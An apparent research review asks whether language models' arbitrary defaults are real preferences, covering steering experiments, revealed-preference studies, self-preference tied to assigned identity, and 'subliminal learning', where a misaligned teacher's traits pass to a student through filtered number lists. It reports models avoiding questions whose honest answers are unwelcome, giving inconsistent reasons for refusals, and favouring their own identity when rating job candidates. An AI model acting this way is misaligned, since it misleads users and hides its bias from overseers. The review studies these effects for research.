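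A 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.47 bits whichever option leads, so the strength of a default may depend partly on something other than which option it favours. If gemma-3-4b-it answers 17 with near certainty, some of that certainty could come from a general tendency to commit to one answer, and a slight lean toward 17 could be enough to make it that answer.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, come close to testing whether trivial choices depend on the same internal direction as choices between good and bad. They recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it supported or opposed 175 value statements, and found the direction along which that activity varied most. Activity along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's final stance.

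They then steered the model along this direction while it chose between two words. For pairs with a good and a bad word, such as "correct" and "incorrect", steering strongly changed the choice, with a slope of 0.795. For neutral pairs, such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the direction behind the model's choices between good and bad words isn't what determines its choices between neutral ones.

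Neither word in a neutral pair is good, so the choice of which to count as positive is arbitrary, and opposite effects on different pairs could cancel in the average. The direction also represents more than what is good, since it almost coincided with a direction that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a related mixing of moral, grammatical and economic value in some models.

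### Moving a choice and ranking the options

A model's choices, like people's, can have causes other than a ranking of the options, so finding a way to change a choice doesn't reveal a ranking. In the mock-shop experiment, for example, the cuff reversed people's default without changing which objects they liked.

The size of the edit needed to change an answer doesn't measure a preference either. In the 17-to-15 case, the edit had to overcome a lead of 0.39 nats, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities (0.596/0.404), so it adds nothing to what the probabilities already showed. A small-improvement test would involve making 15 slightly more useful to the user and checking whether the model switched to it, whereas Huang and Liu's edit changed the model's internal activity and left the options as they were.

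The neuron's effects also don't look like changes in how highly the model values 17. The edit lowered the odds of 17 against 15 but raised its odds against 23 by about half. If it had simply made 17 less attractive, the odds of 17 against every other number should have fallen. Zeroing the neuron also had opposite effects in different ranges, typically cutting the odds of 17 against 15 to about a quarter for 1 to 30 and multiplying them by about four for 1 to 40.

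Choices between tasks give better internal evidence of something like a ranking. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and gave each task the score that best explained the model's choices. They found a direction in the model's activity that predicted the scores of tasks it hadn't been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.87. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, depending on sign and strength. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

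The direction's readings also shifted when the model's grounds for choosing changed. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the readings closely matched changes in how often the model chose tasks about cheese. Under a prompt for an evil character, the readings were higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, reversing the usual order. This is more evidence than Huang and Liu's neuron provides, since the same direction predicts choices, follows changes in them and can cause them. But the steering didn't work on Qwen-3.5-122B with the methods tried, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that the direction is unique.

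A direction fitted to a model's choices can also reflect its habits. If researchers fitted one to number choices, it would score 17 above 18 for any model that usually picks 17, whatever the reason. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) raises a similar difficulty for studies that claim to find pleasure and displeasure in language models. An internal state that predicts or changes behaviour might be a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, or part of how the model portrays a character.

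A direction fitted only to tasks would give a fairer test of a default number. Gilg and colleagues already read their direction after prompts that asked the model to say a given statement, and a researcher could do the same with "Say 17" and "Say 18". If both requests produced the same reading in a model that nearly always answered 17, its default would look more like a pick. If 17 scored higher, and swapping the two numbers' natural readings also swapped the choice, the default would share at least some machinery with the model's choices between tasks.

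## Experiments on whether defaults behave like preferences

Researchers can test whether a default is a preference in the strict sense without examining the model's internals. They can offer the model choices and vary the order of the options, their wording, and what the model must give up to choose each one. They can also check whether the choices predict anything else the model does.

### Making models do the task they choose

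Most earlier studies asked models what they would prefer and left it there. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. Each model saw two options in random order, named one on the first line of its reply, and then did that task. There were three experiments:

- The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.
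- It chose which of two questions to answer. Most of these came from Quora, a question-and-answer website.
- It chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations.

Wang and colleagues call this design incentive-compatible, meaning that the chooser does best by choosing honestly. That is plausible for a person who will have to spend the next hour sorting words. A model also has to produce the answer it named, but this gives it a reason to choose honestly only if it cares which answer it produces, which the experiment was meant to find out. The design does guarantee that the model's behavior matches its stated choice.

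To turn the choices into a ranking, Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between scores. They report the scores in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. If option $i$ comes first on the page and option $j$ second, the chance that the model chooses $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j+\alpha)/400}}$$

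Here $s$ is an option's score and $\alpha$ is the advantage of coming first. With no position bias, an option that leads by 600 points has a 97% chance of winning, because $10^{1.5}$ is about 32 and 32/33 is 0.97.

Position bias strongly affects which question a model chooses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's $\alpha$ for questions was −263, so it favoured whichever question came second. If it scored one question 100 points above another, it would choose the higher-scored question 89% of the time when that question came second, but only 28% of the time when it came first. With $\alpha$ set to zero, the figure would be 64%. The reported scores are meant to measure the model's preference without this position bias.

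Some models chose mostly by position. On the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1, so few of its 720 choices can reveal anything about the tasks themselves. Models that reason before answering had weaker position biases, averaging 94 points on questions, compared with 230 for models that don't.

### Tedious work

In the experiment on length, the longer version always had twice as many items, for example 20 temperatures to convert instead of 10. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks at the same output length, because a model might avoid long replies whatever the task.

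Models usually took the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. The gap was wider in more capable models. The gap's correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that don't.

Wang and colleagues argue that training can't easily explain this, since developers reward models for doing tedious work. But all three tedious tasks have right answers, and none of the creative ones do. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it gets a list of 80 entirely right 45% of the time and a list of 160 only 20% of the time. A model trained to be correct would therefore have reason to choose the shorter list, but that reason wouldn't apply to writing metaphors. The capability trend counts somewhat against this explanation, because more capable models make fewer mistakes.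 A tedious task that models would almost never get wrong, such as copying out one word many times, would help test this explanation.

### Leisure or familiarity

The most striking result concerns what Wang and colleagues call leisure. They first told each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. Llama 3.3 70B then read essays of this kind and wrote casual questions that might have prompted them. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, for instance, became a question about why scientists find fungi so interesting.

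The models ranked twenty leisure questions against 180 real ones in nine categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and product recommendations. Nearly every model placed the leisure questions highest, often by hundreds of points.

A model that writes contemplative essays when left alone also picks contemplative questions from a menu, which shows that a default in one setting can predict choices in another. Nobody has shown this for a default like picking the number 17.

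It is much less clear whether it amounts to wanting leisure. Wang and colleagues built the category from text that models readily produce, so models also readily produce answers to its questions. A model could favour these questions because it assigns their answers a high probability, as raters with a typicality bias favour familiar text. A language model also wrote only the leisure questions, and the instruction to imitate casual human writing may not have removed every trace of that. A fairer comparison would have Llama write questions from ordinary human answers too, and include questions drawn from essays that models can write but rarely do.

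Another of their experiments suggests that the habit is tied to essay writing. When they gave the models "free time" with a command line and web access, contemplation no longer dominated, and the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew fractals and ran Conway's Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If all of them had a general taste for quiet reflection, some of it should have shown up here too.

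### Unwelcome truths

Wang and colleagues also had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column of the table shows four of these effects as the chance of choosing a question with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it (or with a low level of it).

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
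|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. They suggest that models no longer flatter users openly but instead avoid questions where flattery and honesty conflict.

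The avoidance looks robust, but calling it "sycophancy" overstates the evidence. The models had another question to answer, so declining one with an unwelcome answer deceived nobody, and the experiment doesn't show that they would answer less honestly if they had no alternative. The 20 models also agreed only moderately about which questions had unwelcome answers, and each model's score relied on its own labels. A model might label a question's answer unwelcome when it avoids the question for some other reason.

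### Whether the preferences are emergent

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Their examples are the taste for leisure, the aversion to tedium, and the low ranking of real estate work among the occupational tasks.

Developers probably didn't intend to make a model dislike real estate, but rewards can produce unintended preferences. OpenAI, for example, traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward for playful language. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the covert sycophancy may come from human raters' dislike of unwelcome answers. They also concede that, without base models for comparison, they can't say which preferences came from pretraining. "Unexplained" would describe the preferences they found better than "emergent" does.

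As with the one-word answers, agreement between models suggests a shared source rather than separate accidents of training. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of the ten question types had a correlation of 0.79. For the nine occupational sectors, the correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, with a median of 0.53, and a few pairs of models didn't agree at all. The occupational rankings therefore differ more between models, though a sector's score may reflect something about its tasks other than the occupation. Real estate tasks, for example, might depend more often on attached files, which the models did not have when they chose.

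### What a coherent ranking shows

The best-known evidence that models have preferences is the consistency of their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak, and found that larger models' choices came closer to a single consistent ranking. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were also much the same in seven languages and after changes to capitalization, punctuation and spacing. The coin-toss defaults were less stable, since GPT 5.1's bias toward heads nearly disappeared in Chinese.

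Wang and colleagues found a similar trend by counting cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles. But a model that always took the first option would also produce cycles. Because the order of each pair was random, its choices would look like coin flips, and a quarter of all triplets would be cyclic. Part of the apparent gain in coherence comes from weaker position biases. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the trend for occupational tasks weakened so much that it was no longer significant, while the trend for questions weakened less.

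A single ranking may not be the best description of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than one does. The choices it covers include matters of judgment, such as which joke is funnier or whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, and questions of fact, such as which city has more people or which atom has the longer half-life.

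Those last two show why coherence can't establish a preference. A model can rank half-lives consistently because it knows chemistry, without preferring that any atom last longer. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asking models to put names in alphabetical order, which the models did almost perfectly. A coherent ranking shows that the model applies some standard consistently, but only its other behaviour can show whether that standard matters to it.

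### Whether choices predict other conduct

Slama and colleagues measured how five unnamed models from two companies ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. The models chose between the entities in each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences depended little on how the question was asked.

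The researchers then looked at behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice closely followed their own ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they favoured the entity. They nearly always said that giving was a personal decision when the entity was in their favourite quarter, but they gave that reason for only 51–61% of refusals over the bottom quarter, where they more often claimed to be neutral.

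These correlations are strong, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues also acknowledge that describing the decision as subjective in the prompt may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are stronger evidence because the models weren't asked to refuse.

A harder test is whether a model performs better when its work benefits an entity it prefers. Slama and colleagues gave models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models were more accurate when the entity was one they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The differences were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about sixty more correct answers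 in 9,427.

The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that needed web searches or hacking skills, though they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest the rankings probably reflect associations learned from text rather than goals the models pursue. Training to be helpful might also override weak preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed an experiment that makes the second explanation less convincing. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. A panel of three other models, which didn't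 know what was at stake, compared each entry for a high-ranked outcome with one for a low-ranked outcome and judged which was better.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the expected side won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A direct appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |

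The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement, so the first result isn't explained by the models already doing their best. The models also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when no sponsor was mentioned, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time. Consequences can therefore change a model's work, although the ones tested in the first result didn't.

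The experiment is limited because most of its outcomes were good. In three of the four categories, both options saved lives and differed only in whether those lives belonged to people from one country or another, people of one religion or another, or different animals. A person might rank these when pressed and still write an equally good essay for either. The experiment shows that a ranking from forced choices need not motivate anything, but other rankings still might.

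### What models say and what they do

These tests are needed because models can't be relied on to report their preferences accurately. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific cases. The share of answers favouring a given principle, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

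Some of these gaps are not inconsistencies. In one example, the general question asks whether people value looks over money in a partner, while the specific one tells the model that it is Peter and asks it to choose between Veronica and Flora. The two answers can differ because Peter may not share most people's preferences. In another example, the general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, but a later version has a car killing two people instead of one, which could be a principled reason to change the answer. Wang and colleagues add that even the specific cases were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement.

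Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from medical decisions instead. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have an illness, and separately asked it to diagnose the patient as ill or well, or to defer. Suppose missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of illness, calling the patient ill has an expected harm of $1-p$ and calling the patient well has an expected harm of $4p$. These are equal when $p$ is 0.2, so a consistent decision-maker should switch diagnosis there. The researchers could work out how a model weighed the two errors from the probability at which it switched.

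The models were fairly consistent by this measure. They described their trade-offs poorly, and the preferences inferred from their decisions fit those decisions much better than their stated preferences did. In this they resemble the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. Trade-off decisions are better evidence than a plain ranking because they show how much of one thing the model gives up for another.

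### Answers given with sight of earlier answers

Asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o answers 7 about 70% of the time. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, wondered what would happen if it could see its earlier answers. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in a single conversation. Their measure for an answer $a$ is the difference between the two frequencies:

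$$\text{B-score}(a)=P_{\text{single}}(a)-P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

In the single conversation, GPT-4o spread its answers almost evenly, and 7 fell to about 10% of them, which gives a B-score of 0.6.

Vo and colleagues used several wordings for each topic, including one that asked for a random choice and one that asked for an opinion. When GPT-4o could see its earlier answers, the average share of its favourite answer fell from 0.77 to 0.29 for random choices, but only from 0.89 to 0.68 for opinions. When it had to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in fresh conversations, it favoured Biden under both wordings. When it could see its earlier answers, it split its random choices about evenly but kept choosing Biden when asked how it would vote. The researchers conclude that a high B-score indicates a bias and that a score near zero for a frequent answer may indicate a genuine preference.

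The comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish either half of that conclusion. A model that can see its earlier answers has a reason to vary them that it lacks in a fresh conversation, because thirty 7s in a row would be an obvious failure to randomise. A person who liked 7 best could say it when asked once and still vary her answers when asked thirty times. When the request is to randomise, the history therefore gives the model a strong reason to avoid repetition, which could outweigh a mild preference.

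The B-score also doesn't account for the order of the answers. If a model began every conversation with 7 and then went through the other digits, each digit would still make up a tenth of the total, even though the model always chose 7 first.

Conversely, a model may repeat an answer because its earlier answer is in the conversation. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for every prompt because they had noticed that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Vo and colleagues could check for this by inserting false earlier votes for Trump. If GPT-4o then kept voting for Trump, its consistency would come from the conversation history rather than from an opinion.

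The fall from 0.89 to 0.68 on the opinion questions may be the most informative figure. Someone with a favourite digit has no reason to change it when asked again. A model that changes its answer probably had only a weak preference, if any, or took the repeated question as a hint that its answer was wrong.

### A preference copied from irrelevant choices

A model can also pick up a preference from its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They then described what people had chosen. In one study, people took 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which shows a preference for Tenits. In another, people took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone indifferent between the currencies would do.

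The model next had to choose between a lottery and a guaranteed amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, so it was always worth 10. The guaranteed amount was 10, 8 or 5 of one currency.

The models favoured the certain amount when it was in the currency people had chosen. The effect was similar in both studies, even though the choices in the second study were not evidence of which currency people like. GPT-4o's written replies show that it inferred a preference every time.

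The inference is more reasonable than Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest. Their prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", and a reader who believed this might well suppose that the examples were meant to illustrate it. They didn't give the same prompt to people, some of whom might have made the same mistake. Even so, a few lines of nearly uninformative evidence produced a consistent leaning towards one of two equal options.

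That leaning was also weaker when following it meant giving up money. In the study with real evidence of a preference, 37.5% of runs took the certain 10 when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other one. The figure fell to 17% when the certain amount was only 5. The lottery then paid twice as much whatever the outcome, so those runs gave up half the money to get the favoured currency.

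This 17% looks like a strong preference by the strict definition. But a model may keep choosing Tenits because it never compared the amounts, much as Luce's coffee drinker couldn't taste the extra sugar. Sticking with an option despite a disadvantage is evidence of a preference only if the chooser has detected the disadvantage.

### The missing small-improvement test

The currency study comes closest to a small-improvement test, though it made the favoured option worse instead of making the other one better. Even its smallest reduction was large, at a fifth (from 10 to 8). A model that used the currency only to break ties should switch away from it as readily when the amount drops to 9.99 as when it drops to 8, while a model with a mild preference for the currency should switch at 8 but not at 9.99.

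Other experiments involve large penalties. Wang and colleagues describe one by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model plays for points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum. According to Slama and colleagues, most models in that study showed no unified set of preferences.

The tedium experiment could provide finer steps. A tester could offer a model 20 crossword clues or 20 Roman numerals, then shorten the list it rejected one item at a time. Because models choose with some randomness, the share choosing the shortened list would rise gradually. If removing one item moved that share from 10% to 90%, the original choice was probably a tie-break, but if it took ten items, the model was accepting a longer list to get the task it preferred. The test only works if the bonus affects the model's choices, and the experiments with sponsors suggest that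 a promised donation may not.

Testers would also have to allow for options that a model can't compare. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models see an agent's ranking of single items and say which of two bundles the agent prefers. The ranking doesn't always determine the answer. For example, an agent who likes apples best, then pears, then plums, then figs might or might not prefer an apple and a fig to a pear and a plum. Models that were almost always right when the ranking determined the answer did far worse when it didn't. They tended to name the bundle with the top-ranked item.

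These questions are about someone else's preferences, but a model might use the same shortcut for its own choices. It would then choose the apple and fig every time, and adding a grape to the other bundle wouldn't change its choice if it ranked grapes below apples. The test would fail for the same reason it fails with the person who can't compare two holidays but always books the seaside.

### The network and the character it plays

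A default might belong to the network or only to the character that the prompt sets up. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) came across this question by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all paired their own name with the pleasant words. But when they repeated the test with GPT-4o through the API, the effect disappeared.

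This was probably because the websites include information about the model's identity and the API doesn't. So Lehr and colleagues supplied an identity themselves, sometimes a false one. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT, with 50% meaning no preference.

| What GPT-4o knew about its identity | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
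| Programmers' interface, no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

One sentence was enough to create or reverse the preference. The models even favoured Kingo, an AI system the researchers had invented, when told in the prompt that they were Kingo.

The identity also affected judgements with practical consequences, though only slightly. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to a job candidate who had praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons of candidates and products, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity.

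Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't role-play, because an extra instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced it. That argument is weak because the prompt still told the models who they were, and they could have followed the extra instruction while staying in that role. Their better evidence is that models still paired words like "me" and "myself" with pleasant words when they had no assigned identity, and so no role to play except the one training had given them.

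Both descriptions can be right because they apply at different levels. GPT-4o's preference for the name GPT belongs to the character, since changing one line of the prompt can add or remove it. The tendency to favour whatever it identifies as persists through every change of name, so it is a better candidate for a disposition of the network. Hou and Tang's puzzles showed the same pattern, in that a rule persisted when the favourite solution changed.

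Wang and colleagues didn't assign their models a persona, so the aversion to tedium and the taste for leisure may belong to the helpful assistant persona that each model adopts by default. A different persona might reverse these preferences, as the evil character did in Gilg and colleagues' work. Repeating the forced choices with prompts that assign a persona, such as a bored clerk or a keen estate agent, would show which of the 20 models' preferences come from the assistant persona.

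## Arbitrary outputs that identify a model or pass on its traits

The numbers a model writes can carry more information than they seem to. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers that another model with that preference had written. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

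### A liking passed on through numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with open models in five steps:

1. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, using a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message).
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
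3. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without ever seeing the prompt about the animal.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that the student in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, whose teacher was based on GPT-4.1, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without the training. Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) gives 12% as the rate for students of a neutral teacher. That control matters because training on any list of numbers might have changed a model's answer.

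The researchers also worried about numbers with obvious associations. They had come across the effect while studying a model that behaved like an internet troll after training on faulty code. When they asked it for random numbers, it gave ones like 666 and 420, co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley recalls in Dziennik.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja ma własne upodobania?*. They removed such numbers and trained a new model on the rest, but the new model still took on the nasty character.

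Some of the remaining numbers may have subtler associations. Sztyber-Betley says the owl-loving model often wrote 121, and plate 121 of *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. An eagle-loving model wrote 747, the number of a Boeing airliner. These links are easy to find afterwards because almost any number is associated with something, and they don't show that the student needed 121 to learn about owls.

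The effect also depends on the models' starting point, which is a stronger reason to doubt that such associations explain it. According to Sztyber-Betley, GPT-4o passes traits on most strongly to another GPT-4o, and not necessarily to GPT-4.1. If the student were learning from a reference to a bird book, any model whose training covered the book should have been able to do the same.

### The theorem about one small step

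Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step moves its weights either towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, as Madl (2026) summarises the result in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

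The proof needs only a little algebra. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on input $x$ change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T$. If the student trains to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step goes in the direction

$$d\approx\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta\theta_T$$

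The dot product of the two directions shows whether the student is heading the same way as the teacher:

$$\Delta\theta_T\cdot d\approx\mathbb{E}_x\left\lVert J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T\right\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. To this approximation, it is zero only if the teacher's outputs on these inputs stayed the same.

Suppose a model has two weights and a single output for numbers. Learning to like owls changed the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1). The number output rises with the first weight and falls with the second, so $J=(1,-1)$ and the output changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. To match it, the student moves in the direction (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but the dot product of the teacher's change and the student's direction is still positive: 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, the square of the output change. If the teacher's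 change was a small gradient step down a loss that measures distance from liking owls, the student's step lowers that loss too, although its training didn't mention owls.

A student with different starting weights has a different $J$. The gap that training narrows also includes differences unrelated to owls. The two matrices no longer combine into a square, so the dot product can have either sign. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise trace transfer in small networks to a product that becomes a square when both networks start with the same weights.

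The theorem covers only a small first step and doesn't establish how far the student will eventually move. It also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues did find the effect with teachers that had acquired their preference through training.

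In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied what happens after the first step. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three spare outputs, which the teacher's training ignores. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student then classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

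On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, though the average angle between the update and the direction of improvement was within half a degree of a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs about as well as before.

Even when a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, some of the teacher's outputs carry almost nothing about a trait. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained image networks to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained copies of the original networks to match the faulty networks' outputs for handwritten digits. With a narrow, fully connected network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as its teacher. The fault hardly transferred with two convolutional networks,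 a common design for images, because little of the change that caused it showed up in their digit outputs.

### Tokens that overlap

The theorem doesn't explain why particular numbers should go with owls. Zur and colleagues (2025), in *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, proposed that the link lies in the model's last step. A model scores each token $i$ by multiplying its final internal vector $h$ by a fixed row of weights for that token:

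$$u_i=W_i\cdot h$$

The vocabulary contains far more tokens than $h$ has entries, so the rows can't all be at right angles to one another. If liking owls adds a small amount $\varepsilon W_{\text{owl}}$ to $h$, the score of a number $n$ changes by

$$\Delta u_n=\varepsilon\,W_n\cdot W_{\text{owl}}$$

Numbers whose rows overlap with the row for "owl" therefore become slightly more likely. When a student learns to write those numbers more often, its own vector shifts towards their rows, which also raises the score of "owl".

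This can't be the whole explanation. Blank and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect persisted after training only on tokens without this overlap. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

Madl tested the effect of the overlap by removing it. The teachers' favourite in this test was a digit instead of an animal, and the students trained on number lists with that digit left out of the loss, so they were never directly trained to write it. Their probability of giving the favourite digit still rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, averaged over six digits. When Madl then removed from that digit's row whatever it shared with its closest neighbours, mostly other number tokens, the transferred preference fell to 0.000. An edit of the same size in random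 directions left the preference intact, and a second model family gave similar results.

The students therefore needed the overlap to express this preference. But the preference was small. Even students trained directly on the favourite digit gave it a probability of only 0.07 to 0.23. Madl doesn't claim that preferences in general transfer mainly through overlap. Transfer from one number to another is also less surprising than transfer from numbers to owls, because number tokens have similar uses and tend to have similar rows.

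Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, used prompts without any training to study the link between numbers and animals in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model that it loved one of 1,110 numbers, and Velmurugan measured how this affected its probability of naming each of 18 animals as its favourite. The average correlation between that probability and the overlap of the rows was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one. Correlations of this size account for less than 4% and about 1% of the variation, respectively.

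Velmurugan also copied the internal vector at the answer position from one number prompt to another, halfway through the network. In the larger model, the final answer then mostly followed the copied vector, so much of what determines the animal is already in place long before the output rows are used. In the smaller model, copying the vector had hardly any effect. The study compared only two models, so it can't establish a trend with size, and it involved no training, so it can't show what causes subliminal learning. But fixed overlap is clearly a poor guide to which number goes with which animal.

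### What the student picks up

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers teachers that were only prompted. They averaged the changes the prompt made to the teacher's internal vectors and used the result as a steering direction. They then steered an ordinary copy of the model along this direction without the prompt, and it wrote numbers that passed on the liking. When they removed the direction from a prompted teacher as it wrote, almost nothing passed on.

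Training gave the student a closely aligned direction of its own. Resetting the student to its original values along that direction removed more than half of the liking it had acquired.

A single direction in a model can favour owls when the model talks about animals and shift the digits in a way peculiar to that model when it writes numbers. A student model with the same starting weights can reproduce the shifted digits by learning the direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. The same lists of numbers do little to pass the preference on to a different model. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote when it had that trait.

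The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that Blank and colleagues could induce by steering were generally the ones that students acquired from training on numbers. Neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Velmurugan found that the published transfer results for 16 animals correlated more strongly with steering (0.77) than with row overlap (0.56). That difference isn't decisive, given so few animals and one training run for each.

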